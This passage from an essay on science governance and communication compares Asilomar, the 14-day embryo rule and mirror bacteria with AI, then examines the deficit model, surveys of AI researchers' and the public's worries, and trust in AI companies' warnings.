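Critics of Asilomar complain that it dealt only with laboratory safety, though few fault how it handled that subject. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) recounts that the biologist David Baltimore, one of the organisers, excluded the genetic engineering of humans and military uses at the opening session. The organisers considered inviting Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist, but did not invite him after he proposed to talk about eugenics and who controls research. Activist scientists from Science for the People sent an open letter urging that the pause continue until the public had a say, but the meeting never formally discussed it. The 16 journalists who attended had to promise to publish nothing until the meeting was over.

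The organisers also kept quiet about money. In November 1974, between the letter and the meeting, Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's technique. Berg knew, and worried that publicity about the patent would derail the discussion of safety. Cohen insisted that he would not profit personally, but Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in April 1976. The race to make insulin in bacteria soon strained the rules. In early 1977 researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, copied the rat insulin gene using material that the NIH had not yet certified, and they kept working with the results for a time after discovering the breach.

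Defenders of Asilomar can point to its speed. The scientists there barely agreed on containment in three and a half days, and they would probably have agreed on nothing if they had also tried to settle eugenics, weapons and patents. The outcome does well on three of the four governance tests. The rules came before there was an industry to resist them. They were too strict for what turned out to be a small risk, but the people who wrote them had said this might happen, and the NIH began to relax them within four years. Parts of them are still in force. The record on trust is much weaker. Fredrickson himself describes half a decade of recriminations in Congress, town meetings and the courts. Those years might have been calmer if people outside the field had been at Asilomar, though the public might also have become alarmed sooner.

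The argument was still going at the fiftieth anniversary in February 2025, when more than 300 people met at the same site. Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* describes a deliberately wider group than in 1975, with regulators, social scientists, artists and journalists as well as biologists. They produced 27 short statements on governing biotechnology, which the organisers called "entreaties". One reflection on the meeting, from NC State, concluded that the field lacked "not just more oversight, but better engagement". An anniversary essay on the Center for Genetics and Society's site, *Taking responsibility*, goes further and argues that self-regulation protected scientists' autonomy for a while but eventually bred "reactive distrust". That is a historical judgement, not a measurement. The European fight over GM food is consistent with it, but BSE and the lack of any benefit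 to shoppers explain much of that fight.

### The 14-day rule

Unlike Berg, British embryologists did not start the controversy over their own work. The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF) was born in 1978. By then scientists could keep human embryos alive in a dish for several days, and no law governed what they did with them. In 1982 the government asked a committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock for advice. In 1984 the committee recommended allowing research on embryos for up to 14 days after fertilisation and making it a crime to go further.

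The committee chose 14 days because the primitive streak, a faint line that marks where the body will form, appears at about that point. Before then an embryo can split into twins, and it has no trace of a nervous system, so the committee could be confident that it felt nothing. But embryos develop at slightly different rates, and a law that referred to the streak would have left every case open to argument between experts. Warnock preferred a number of days, which voters could understand and an inspector with no training in embryology could enforce. BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* (2026) quotes her as saying that "everyone can count up to 14, and everyone can keep and examine records."

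Warnock later said that the 14-day limit was the only reason her proposals got through Parliament, according to BioEdge. The voting record suggests that the limit was not enough by itself. In February 1985, seven months after her report proposed it, MPs voted 238 to 66 for a bill by Enoch Powell that would have banned embryo research. The bill failed only because its opponents used up the time available. In April 1990, with the same limit proposed, MPs voted 364 to 193 to allow the research.

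Scientists and doctors were largely responsible for what changed in between. The Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists set up a voluntary licensing body in 1985, which inspected laboratories and held them to the 14-day limit before any law required it. Researchers joined sympathetic MPs and patients in a campaign group called Progress, and introduced politicians to families with inherited diseases. They also began to call the embryo before day 14 a "pre-embryo", and opponents objected that researchers had coined the word to win the argument. A few days before the 1990 vote, doctors in London announced the first pregnancies from embryos tested for a genetic disease, which gave MPs a concrete benefit to weigh against their unease.

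The American case also suggests that a good limit needs an institution to support it. A US advisory board proposed the same 14-day limit in 1979, five years before Warnock. The Baker Institute (2022) notes that the proposal never became law, although American scientists still use the limit as a guide.

The British rule easily passes the test of timing. Nobody kept an embryo alive for close to 14 days until 2016, so scientists gave up almost nothing for the first 26 years of the Act. The rule has lasted for more than 35 years, and by IVF's fortieth anniversary Highfield could count 12 countries with the limit in law. Evidence can't settle whether the limit fits the risk, because it is a moral compromise, and people who think an embryo has full human rights from fertilisation never accepted it. The Progress Educational Trust credits the rule with giving embryology its credibility. The charity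 grew out of the 1980s campaign, so it is not a neutral source on public trust, but Parliament was confident enough in the system to permit mitochondrial donation under it in 2015.

A numerical limit that is easy to defend is also hard to change. PoliticsHome reports that some scientists and ethicists now want the limit on embryo research extended to 28 days, and that the regulator asked the government to modernise the law in 2023 but got no formal response. Warnock opposed an early extension because she thought the public needed more time to understand what researchers were doing. The Asilomar rules could loosen within four years because the scientists who wrote them had presented them as provisional, whereas Warnock had offered Parliament a fixed limit.

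### Mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that mirror each other like a pair of hands, and life uses only one of the two. A mirror bacterium would have all of these molecules reversed. Nobody has made one, but some biologists wanted to, partly because it could produce mirror-image drugs in bulk. These drugs last longer in the body because its enzymes struggle to break them down. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded two grants totalling nearly $4 million towards designing and building mirror cells, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025).

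Mirror bacteria are frightening because of the same property that makes the drugs attractive. Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might miss mirror bacteria, and the viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect them. Some bacteria live on light and simple chemicals that have no handedness, as the microbiologist Deepa Agashe explained in The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth*, and this weakened the reassuring idea that mirror bacteria would starve because most food has the wrong handedness. Enthusiasm for the project faded as synthetic biologists talked to people in other fields.

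In December 2024, 38 scientists asked in *Science* that nobody try to create mirror bacteria, and that funders refuse to pay for such work, unless strong new evidence showed it to be safe (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024, *Confronting risks of mirror life*). They did not ask for limits on mirror-image drugs. A technical report of about 300 pages set out their reasoning, including an estimate that mirror bacteria were probably more than a decade away. *Danger in the mirror*, in The Biologist, reports that some of the scientists had worked towards mirror life before deciding against it, and that they did not believe anyone was still trying. One signatory, George Church, had been in the Harvard laboratories during the recombinant DNA dispute. He thinks people then worried almost entirely about accidents and overlooked deliberate misuse.

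The response so far has consisted mostly of meetings. The Institut Pasteur and the University of Manchester have hosted discussions, and the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, through which the authors organise their follow-up work, asked the US National Academies for a workshop. *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) records what the workshop's speakers said, but such proceedings do not carry the National Academies' own recommendations. In March 2026 the United Nations' scientific advisory board concluded that the ability to make mirror life was growing, according to BBC Science Focus. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, from the research organisation RAND, recommends working openly with China, on the grounds that secrecy is infeasible and that cooperating only with allies could provoke a competition to build the organism.

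Yet Parker, Crawford and colleagues (2026) observed in *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* that governments had still not set out any policy by the end of July 2026, and that few people outside the field had heard of the subject. The *Science* article has apparently secured restraint, but only for as long as everyone with the skill to make mirror bacteria agrees with it. Scientists may also never learn whether the restraint fitted the risk, because the only conclusive test would be to build the organism. Scientists at Asilomar had a milder version of this problem. Some of the experiments they restricted were the ones that would show whether the danger was real, but they could do them in small steps behind airlocks.

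### Practices that recur

Berg, Warnock's committee and the mirror life authors worked in different ways, but four practices turn up repeatedly.

| Practice | Recombinant DNA | Embryo research | Mirror bacteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| A specific request | Put off two kinds of experiment | Stop at 14 days | Do not build one or fund the attempt |
| Published reasoning | A letter, then a scale matching precautions to risk | A government committee's report | A 300-page technical report |
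| Speakers gave something up | Their own experiments | Very little before 2016 | Research that some of them had begun |
| A body able to act | The NIH, through its grants | Parliament, then a regulator | None has acted yet |

All three columns include a specific request, which is more practical than a general expression of concern because anyone can see whether people are complying. Giving something up seems to help less than people assume. It made Berg's letter hard to dismiss as posturing, but the embryologists got a lasting law without it. The last row matters most for whether a warning becomes a rule, and the failed American proposal for a 14-day limit is consistent with this. With so few cases, though, other explanations are possible, such as Britain's greater willingness to legislate on medical ethics.

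### Why AI is a harder case

AI researchers have openly borrowed from Asilomar. In January 2017 a group of them met at the same conference centre and agreed on 23 principles for beneficial AI, none of which named an experiment to stop. The organisers of the 2025 anniversary meeting put AI on their programme, as the Science History Institute's *2025 Gordon Cain Conference* page shows. But AI researchers lack several of the conditions that helped the biologists.

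In 1975 most of the leading recombinant DNA researchers could fit into one room, and the NIH funded the great majority of American projects in the field, so it could enforce its guidelines by withholding money. No funder has that power over AI. Private companies in several countries build the strongest models, and anyone can download and modify open-weight models.

Commercial pressure is also far stronger in AI than it was in early recombinant DNA research. Berg wrote in *Nature* in 2008 that scientists at publicly funded institutions should raise concerns as early as possible, because once corporate scientists dominate a field it is too late. Yi's history suggests that even Asilomar was barely early enough, since a patent application had already been filed and a company would be founded a year later. Genentech's early insulin work was funded by a $100,000 investment, yet competition over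 the insulin gene tempted good laboratories to cut corners. Leading AI companies have raised many billions of dollars.

AI also has no obvious equivalent of the 14-day limit on embryo research. It is clear whether an embryo has passed that limit, or whether a bacterium is a mirror organism, but AI systems improve by degrees, and the skills that make a model useful for fixing software also make it useful for attacking software. Legislators have tried to draw a line based on the number of calculations used to train a model, and the European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25. Developers can count calculations as easily as embryologists count days, but they also keep finding ways to get more ability out of the same number. A threshold that covers only the most capable models one year can therefore miss equally capable ones a few years later.

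## Deciding whether to inform, persuade or consult

AI researchers who speak in public usually have one of three purposes. Some want to inform people, so that they understand the evidence well enough to make up their own minds, as METR does when it publishes its test results. Others want to persuade people to back a particular measure, as AI company employees did when they signed "Pacing the Frontier". A few want to consult, which means asking what people know or value before making a decision that the answers could change. The Cambridge city council consulted when it gave the recombinant DNA dispute to nine residents.

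The deficit model holds that people oppose a technology only because they lack knowledge. If this is true, informing people will also persuade them, and there is no reason to consult them. Whether it is true depends partly on how closely knowledge and attitudes are related, which social scientists have measured for decades.

### How much knowledge predicts

In *Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures*, Allum, Sturgis and colleagues (2008) pooled 193 national surveys conducted in 40 countries between 1989 and 2004. They reanalysed the raw data rather than combine published results, because journals are more likely to publish striking findings. Each survey included a short quiz, with true-or-false statements such as "lasers work by focusing sound waves", and asked about attitudes to science in general or to a particular technology. The team calculated how well quiz scores predicted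 favourable attitudes among people of the same age, sex and education.

The coefficient, which is roughly a correlation, averaged 0.08, and was 0.14 for general knowledge and general attitudes to science. Knowledge therefore accounts for only about 0.6% and 2% of the variation in attitudes, respectively. If you picked two people at random, the one who knew more science would also think better of it about 54 times in 100.

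The link was even weaker for some subjects. General knowledge had almost no relation to attitudes to GM food, and knowledge of biology predicted them only weakly, with a coefficient of about 0.07 in the team's model. People who scored well on the quiz were slightly less likely to expect science to solve environmental problems.

Most of those surveys came from rich and middle-income democracies. *Testing the cultural-invariance hypothesis* (Sturgis, Brunton-Smith and colleagues, 2024) repeated the analysis with a 2018 survey of 149,014 people in 144 countries. People who knew more about science were more positive about it in every country except Morocco. The coefficient was 0.158, which corresponds to about 2.5% of the variation.

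Even if the true coefficient were twice as large as the estimate, knowledge would account for only a tenth of the variation in attitudes. Defenders of the deficit model can fairly object that the estimate is too low because the test of knowledge was crude. It had three questions, one of which asked whether the person had ever heard of a vaccine. The direction of cause is also uncertain, since people who already like science may read more about it. Sturgis and colleagues note that studies which gave people information and then measured their attitudes have offered at best mixed support for the deficit model.

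Knowledge can also strengthen opinions on both sides. Allum and colleagues describe British research from 1992 in which people who knew a lot about agricultural biotechnology tended to view it either very positively or very negatively. In another British study, people who knew more science were less favourable to research on human embryos.

Nobody has published a comparable analysis for AI, and the smaller studies have mixed results. People who understand AI better are often more optimistic about it but can worry more about certain risks, according to GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a review of opinion research. *Public skepticism about the use of AI in scientific research* reports a UK survey of 1,465 people in which 77% supported public funding for science, but only 42% supported it when the scientists used generative AI. Support fell most among people who knew more about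 science, the reverse of what the deficit model predicts.

People have not become more positive about AI as it has become more familiar, either. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026) reports that the share of UK adults who see more risks than benefits in AI rose from 48% in October 2023 to 52% in June 2026, as chatbots became part of ordinary life. The change is small, and AI itself changed over the same period, so greater familiarity may not have caused it. But the trend does not support a company's expectation that people will like AI once they have tried it.

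### What the sheep farmers knew

The deficit model also assumes that experts have the relevant knowledge and the public lacks it. The best-known evidence against this is *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (Wynne, 1992), a study based on interviews with sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England, after the Chernobyl nuclear accident.

In May 1986, thunderstorms washed radioactive caesium from Chernobyl onto the Cumbrian hills. Scientists and political leaders dismissed the effects as negligible. On 20 June the government suddenly banned farmers there from moving or slaughtering sheep, and said the ban would last about three weeks. After three weeks, it extended the ban indefinitely.

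The scientists had based their forecast on alkaline clay soils, which trap caesium so that plants cannot absorb it, but the hills have acid peat, where caesium stays available to roots. Grass took it up, sheep ate the grass, and the cycle repeated. The mistake became clear only over the next two years, as contamination stayed high. Through the summer of 1986 the scientists still expected levels to fall soon, and they advised farmers to hold on to their lambs. Some who did lost their compensation because they missed the deadline for selling their animals. The last British restrictions ended in 2012.

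The farmers could not have corrected the scientists' soil chemistry, but they knew things about sheep that the scientists needed to know. In one experiment, scientists spread the mineral bentonite on the ground to see whether it would bind the caesium, and fenced sheep into small plots for comparison. The farmers warned that hill sheep are used to roaming and would lose condition behind fences, which would ruin the results. The scientists ignored them, then quietly abandoned the experiment for that reason. Officials also advised keeping lambs on the cleaner grass in the valleys, although every hill farmer knew there was far too little of it, and one said the valley would be a desert within days.

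Wynne also asked why many farmers did not believe that the caesium came from Chernobyl, even though scientists had explained that the ratio between two forms of caesium pointed clearly to it. The farmers responded by talking about the secrecy after a 1957 reactor fire at the nearby Sellafield nuclear site, then called Windscale. Wynne at first thought they had missed the question, then realised that they did not believe the scientists because of how the authorities had treated them before. It later emerged that only about half the caesium had come from Chernobyl, and the rest from other sources, including weapons tests and the 1957 fire.

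The farmers also made mistakes; one thought that steam from Sellafield's cooling towers had carried the contamination to the hills. Interviews in a single district cannot show how often lay people know something that experts have missed. Wynne later worked on the GM focus groups, so the two studies are not fully independent evidence about how the public thinks.

In *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, Collins and Evans draw a narrower lesson from the case. They treat the farmers as specialists without credentials, whose expertise in hill farming came from experience. They also separate expertise from political rights, and argue that technical decisions sometimes need less public involvement.

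Their distinction helps with AI because it separates consulting people for what they know from consulting them because they have a claim to a say. A social worker who uses an AI tool to write up visits knows which errors could put a child at risk, and the tool's developers probably do not. A parent whose family appears in those notes may know nothing about the tool, but still has a claim to a say in whether the council uses it. Neither of them can tell the developers whether a training method makes a model deceptive. A researcher who asks them this will waste their time and may wrongly conclude that consultation is useless.

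### When information helps

Facts can still correct a specific error, such as the belief that American maize would poison Zambians, even if they leave people's wider objections untouched. People also need some information before anyone can usefully consult them, because they cannot object to a system they have never heard of, even if it treats them badly. Communications of the ACM's *What Do You Think About AI?* reports that 61% of UK adults in a recent survey had heard of large language models such as ChatGPT, but only 18% knew that AI might help decide who gets welfare benefits.

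The Science Museum Group's *Britain's science paradox* reports that nearly two-thirds of UK adults would like to see or hear more about science, up from less than half in 2019. The Royal Institution's *What do the UK public really think about science?* reports that many adults already feel fairly well informed about AI, yet 33% think its benefits outweigh its risks and 36% think the reverse. People want to know who controls AI, who regulates it and how it will affect their daily lives, which are often not the topics researchers most like to explain. Participants in the GM focus groups asked similar questions about crops.

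Information seems to work best when people can question it. TechRound describes workshops that the British innovation charity Nesta ran on Magic Notes, an AI tool that transcribes and summarises social workers' meetings. After discussing and testing it, 74% of participants thought its benefits outweighed its risks, and support rose as they learned how it worked and how people reviewed its output. Participants also had time, a working tool and someone to answer their questions, so the added knowledge that the deficit model emphasises may not fully explain their support.

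### What AI researchers think of the public

The largest survey of AI researchers' attitudes suggests that many of them accept the deficit model. For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a team at University College London (UCL) gathered the names of 165,226 people who had posted AI papers online between January 2020 and February 2024. The team emailed 99,516 of them, chosen at random, kept the survey open from 20 June to 22 July 2024, and analysed 4,260 replies from people in more than 90 countries.

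The team reports a response rate of 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the survey. Only 5.3% of those invited finished it, and the team analysed replies from 4.3%. The team acknowledges that people with strong views about AI and society may have been keener to answer. The survey was in English, 81% of respondents were men, and 77% worked in universities or research organisations. Some were specialists in other sciences who only use AI. The results therefore describe a broad and mostly academic research community much better than they describe the few companies that build the most capable models.

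*Visions, values, voices* (UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, 2025) reports that the AI researchers surveyed tended to hold a deficit model of the public. They wanted the public involved downstream, once a product exists and the remaining questions are about its use, rather than upstream, while researchers are still deciding what to build. In the free-text answers, 5.4% named the public's poor understanding of AI as their greatest worry, while only 0.1%, about four people, named the public's lack of involvement.

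The public seems to want a say earlier than that. TechRound reports a survey in which 52% of respondents wanted public involvement before AI enters public services, while 20% would leave the decision to technical specialists. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because for a laboratory, the decision to bring a finished tool into a hospital is still downstream. Although 64% of UK adults say scientists should have to involve all groups in their research, the Science Museum Group notes that most are not keen to take part themselves.

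#### Agreement on harms, disagreement on benefits

The UCL team took some of its questions from a 2023 Office for National Statistics survey of the UK public. When asked to pick AI's likely negative effects from a list, researchers and the public most often chose the same three: disinformation, the use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) gives the researchers' figures as 77%, 65% and 59%. The two groups differed only at fourth place, where researchers chose reduced social contact and the public chose worse customer service.

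They differed far more over benefits. Among researchers, 54% thought that AI's benefits outweighed its risks, 33% thought the two were about equal, and 9% thought the risks were greater. Among the UK public, 28% thought the risks were greater, and 36% did not think AI could improve people's lives at all, a view that fewer than 1% of researchers shared. The researchers came from around the world and the public from only one country, although the team found no substantial difference between UK researchers and the rest.

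A survey cannot show whether people would see more benefit in AI if they knew as much as researchers do, because researchers differ from the public in more than knowledge. People who expect little good from AI rarely make a career of it, and researchers' salaries and reputations depend on its success.

Researchers are not simply enthusiasts, either. Luye Bao, Mikhaila Calice and Dominique Brossard surveyed 2,352 AI scientists, with a response rate of about 8%, and compared them with the public using a statistical method that groups people who answered similarly. O'Donovan and colleagues summarise the results.

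| View of AI's risks and benefits | AI scientists | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent (high risks and high benefits) | 40.9% | 21.2% |
| Ambiguous | 28.8% | 45.9% |
| Positive | 20.6% | 4.4% |
| Sceptical | 9.5% | 25.3% |
| Indifferent | 0.2% | 3.1% |

The most common view among the scientists was that AI brings both great risks and great benefits. Researchers who only warn or only reassure, perhaps because a clear message seems more persuasive, give the public a poor idea of what their colleagues think.

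AI experts and the public differ more in their outlook on AI than in their views on regulating it. Communications of the ACM reports that 15% of the AI experts in Pew's survey were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 51% of the American public. But 56% of the experts and 58% of the public worried that the United States would not go far enough in regulating it. Because most people already share this worry, a researcher who wants stricter rules does not need to make the public more pessimistic about AI. They may get further by explaining which rule they want and what it would do.

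The UCL respondents thought it more important for society to debate AI's risks than its benefits. But they and the public already broadly agree about which harms matter most, so both would probably learn more from debating who will benefit from AI, and whether ordinary people will benefit at all.

### The 3% who named existential risk

The UCL survey also asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted 3,718 written answers by hand into 51 categories, assigning each answer to as many as three. Malicious use was the most common worry (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). About 126 people (3.4%) mentioned existential risk.

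In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam answers the title question with "Our survey suggests not". Karanam, who was the main coder of the written answers, concedes in the article that the 3% figure does not tell the whole story. The survey question cannot support the headline, because it asked people to choose one worry and did not measure how seriously they take the others. Most homeowners insure against fire, though few would name it as their greatest worry about their house.

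American opinion shows how far the two measures can differ. In September 2026, 73% of adults told Quinnipiac University Poll that they were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival, but people were much more worried about humans using AI to harm others. If the pollsters had asked for a single greatest worry, they might have found that hardly anyone named extinction.

Surveys that ask researchers for probabilities give a very different impression. According to *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025), between 37.8% and 51.4% of the 2,778 researchers in a 2023 survey saw at least a 10% chance of consequences as serious as human extinction. O'Donovan and colleagues criticise that survey for treating researchers as forecasters. But the two results are compatible, because someone can put the chance of extinction at 10% and still worry most about disinformation, which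 is already happening.

The 3% for existential risk also depends on how the coders defined their categories. They counted worries about alignment and control, meaning whether AI will act as people intend, separately (4.0% of answers), along with advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). Together with existential risk, these come to at most 12%, slightly more than malicious use, though some answers may be counted twice and not all of them concern extinction. Grouping also raises the total for more immediate worries, since nearly a quarter of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. Overall, these answers suggest that no single worry dominated, and that most researchers who had to name one chose something more immediate than extinction.

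As Tech Brew points out, the answers also predate reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a three-round Delphi study, in which experts see a summary of the group's answers and can then revise their own. They judged that if the world carried on as usual, 18 of the 24 risks each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. Losses of $100 billion were enough to count as a catastrophe, so these are not estimates of extinction. Because they rated each risk separately, the experts could say that many were serious, which UCL's question did not allow. They put five risks above 10% even with practical precautions in place. These included weapons and cyberattacks as well as inequality and unemployment, so the experts' concerns did not divide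 neatly between present harms and distant ones.

In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. In the earlier UCL survey, four in ten said that AI should not be developed as quickly as possible, and 29% said that it should. The questions differ too much to measure a change in opinion, because a person can oppose developing AI as quickly as possible without wanting to slow it down. Still, anyone who tells an audience in late 2026 that only 3% of researchers worry about extinction is misreading a question from mid-2024.

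### Matching the format to the purpose

Speakers can identify their real purpose by asking what the audience could say that would change their plans. If the answer is nothing, they are informing or persuading, and should not call the event a consultation. Persuasion is legitimate when its aim is clear, as in an open letter with a clear request. But when a speaker presents a case for one policy as a neutral account of the facts, listeners who notice may doubt the facts as well.

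Speakers who want to persuade should also check whether their audience disagrees with them. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that before a Harvard event on existential risk, audience members put the chance of human extinction or severe disempowerment at 50.5% on average, compared with 16.2% among researchers in the 2023 survey. Most people who choose to attend such an event don't need convincing, so their applause is weak evidence that the argument would persuade others.

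The table below lists two forms of consultation, because asking people for practical knowledge requires a different format from asking them what they value. The entries are judgements based on evidence about AI and older technologies, and nobody has tested the formats against each other for AI.

| Purpose | Format that suits it | What success looks like | Usual mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inform | Published results, briefings and talks with time for questions | People can state the finding and its main uncertainty, whatever they then decide | Treating continued opposition as proof that people did not understand |
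| Persuade | An open letter, article or testimony that asks for a specific measure | Support for that measure grows among people who did not already favour it | Presenting the case as neutral information |
| Consult people with practical knowledge | Interviews, site visits and trials with those who will use the system or live with it | Developers change the design or the test because of what they learn | Asking once the design is final, or asking about matters outside people's experience |
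| Consult the public about values | A public engagement exercise before the decision | Decision-makers reply to the conclusions and can point to what they changed | Using the event to win consent for a settled plan |

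## Being believed: employers, financial interests and taking sides on policy

A researcher who chooses the right purpose and format can still fail to persuade an audience that doubts them. Psychologists usually divide trust in an expert into three judgements: competence (whether they know the subject), honesty (whether they report what they know without slanting it) and goodwill (whether they care what happens to people like the listener). People can rate the same expert very differently on each. The Cumbrian sheep farmers rejected the scientists' account of Chernobyl mainly because the authorities had been secretive about an earlier reactor fire, which is a judgement about honesty more than competence.

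People in most countries rate scientists' competence above their honesty and their concern for others. Cologna, Mede and colleagues (2025) surveyed 71,922 people for *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* and found that 78% thought scientists were qualified to do important research, but only 57% thought most scientists were honest, and 56% thought they cared about people's well-being.

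### Where AI scientists fall short

AI scientists have the same weakness to a greater degree. Walter and colleagues surveyed 1,538 Americans about climate scientists in November 2023, and 1,716 about AI scientists and scientists in general in February 2025. Respondents rated scientists on 13 statements, which the team grouped into five factors. Credibility covers competence, trustworthiness and shared values. Prudence covers whether scientists cut corners, feel superior to others or create unintended consequences. The other three are freedom from bias, self-correction, and benefit to the country and to the respondent. Higher scores in the table are always more favourable.

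| Statement, rated from 1 to 5 | AI scientists | Scientists in general | Climate scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are competent | 3.65 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Are trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.56 | 3.62 |
| Share my values | 2.67 | 3.19 | 3.31 |
| Avoid unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.85 | 2.99 |
| Do not cut corners | 2.80 | 2.91 | 3.12 |
| Benefit me | 3.34 | 3.88 | 3.29 |

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General*, a summary of the study, attributes the poor ratings to doubts about prudence, specifically the belief that AI science is causing unintended consequences. AI scientists got their lowest score on that statement, and it accounts for about three-quarters of the prudence gap between them and scientists in general. But it doesn't fully explain the ratings, because AI scientists trailed scientists in general by as much on shared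 values (0.52 points on each) and by slightly more on personal benefit (0.54) and trustworthiness (0.59). Unintended consequences produced the widest gap only in the comparison with climate scientists.

AI scientists scored almost as well as scientists in general on cutting corners, so respondents apparently do not think people in the field are unusually careless. They do expect the work itself to have unintended effects. A researcher who warns that humans may lose control of AI is therefore telling listeners something many of them already suspect. The warning could make the researcher seem honest, or it could convince listeners that the whole field is reckless. We can't tell which from this survey, because it didn't show respondents any messages.

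### Working for a company

Walter and colleagues did not ask who the AI scientists worked for, and employers make a large difference to trust. Duffy, Cohen and Morini (2026) analysed a YouGov survey of 4,262 UK adults in *Trust in scientists*, a King's College London report. They found that 63% of people rated their trust in scientists overall at seven or more out of ten, which the report counts as high trust. Only 34% gave scientists at private companies a rating that high, and 42% did so for those who work for government.

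The question covered every kind of company scientist, including those who develop drugs or food, so it does not measure trust in AI researchers. Still, there is little reason to expect people to trust AI companies more. Semafor reports a Bentley University and Gallup poll in which 27% of Americans trusted businesses to use AI responsibly.

The low figure for company scientists probably reflects doubts about their honesty and their goodwill. In the King's survey, 46% of people agreed that scientists won't publish results their funders dislike, and only 16% disagreed, according to Research Agenda's *Public trust in scientists* (2026). Duffy and colleagues conclude that trust depends less on whether people see scientists as expert than on whether they feel scientists are "on the side of people like them". Times Higher Education's *Reform UK voters feel scientists are not ‘on their side’* reports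 that 71% of Green supporters feel this, compared with 32% of supporters of Reform UK, a right-wing populist party. Wellcome, the research charity that funded the survey, likewise finds that concerns about political influence and financial interests often drive scepticism about science in Britain.

A company researcher who responds to doubt by listing their qualifications is defending the part of trust that most listeners already grant.

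### Whether company warnings are marketing

Critics make two charges against AI companies that warn about AI. The first is that the warnings are advertising, because saying a product could end civilisation implies that it is extraordinarily powerful. The second is that the companies are seeking rules that favour them, because a company with thousands of employees can afford licences and audits that would ruin a small competitor.

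The money at stake makes both charges plausible. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes Anthropic as a public company worth $1 trillion, so a 1% change in its valuation is $10 billion. The company's lobbying has also drawn criticism. In October 2026 Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for regulation, objected to leaked draft legislation that Anthropic had secretly circulated to US lawmakers. According to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Examines Anthropic's IPO Filing and Its AI Narrative* (2026), Calvin asked why anyone should trust the company. Amodei replied that its strategy had always been a "race to the top", in which a company that builds responsibly at the frontier raises standards for others. Calvin wants more regulation, so hostility to rules does not explain his complaint.

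Defenders reply that the warnings are admissions that hurt the companies making them. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that its views on safety could bring it "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". A prospectus is the document a company must publish before selling shares to the public. It deserves more weight than a blog post because investors can sue a company for misleading them. But lawyers also fill these documents with every risk they can think of, because a company is harder to sue over a risk it has listed. About 100 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's prospectus dealt with risks.

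There is better evidence that fear is bad for business. Axios' *The AI twilight zone* (2026) describes AI companies as in "full panic" because the public dislikes AI and hates data centres. Warnings of extinction seem unlikely to win the public over, although they may still impress investors and recruits. Researchers also feared extinction before the companies had much to sell. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) cites a 2022 survey in which the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe.

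#### When a statement against interest persuades

Speakers are more likely to be believed when they argue against their own interest. In *On increasing the persuasiveness of a low prestige communicator*, Walster, Aronson and Abrahams (1966) gave students arguments about how much power prosecutors should have, and attributed them to either a prosecutor or a convicted criminal. The criminal persuaded hardly anyone when he argued for less power, but was highly effective when he argued for more. Berinsky (2017), in *Rumors and Health Care Reform*, found a similar effect in politics. A false rumour held that Barack Obama's health reforms would create "death panels" to decide who received care, and a correction worked best when it came from a Republican, whose party stood to gain from the rumour.

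The effect requires listeners to see what the speaker stands to lose. Listeners know that criminals do not want stronger prosecutors, but an AI company's interests are much less obvious. A single statement about extinction might lose the company a customer, attract an investor and encourage a law that hurts its rivals. RAND Europe's *Examining public trust in science* also notes that there is little empirical research on signals of trustworthiness that are hard to fake, so the case for admissions against the speaker's own interest rests mostly on older experiments about other subjects.

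Companies that build the technology they warn about face a further difficulty, because their conduct can seem to contradict their warnings. *Statements about climate researchers' carbon footprints affect their credibility and the impact of their advice* (Attari, Krantz and Weber, 2016) reports that American participants found a fictional climate researcher less credible, and were less inclined to follow the researcher's advice, when the researcher's own energy use produced a large carbon footprint. Most people would call that hypocrisy, although it has no bearing on whether the advice is correct. An AI company can argue that someone more careless would build the technology anyway. That is a better justification than frequent flyers usually have, but listeners have to accept it before they will accept the company's warning.

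#### What half of Americans believe

The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a Politico poll on the motives of AI leaders who warn that the technology could kill humanity. The pollster Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults online from 13 to 15 September 2026, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. About half thought these leaders genuinely believe their warnings. Another 26% thought the warnings were marketing, meant to make AI products look more powerful or important.

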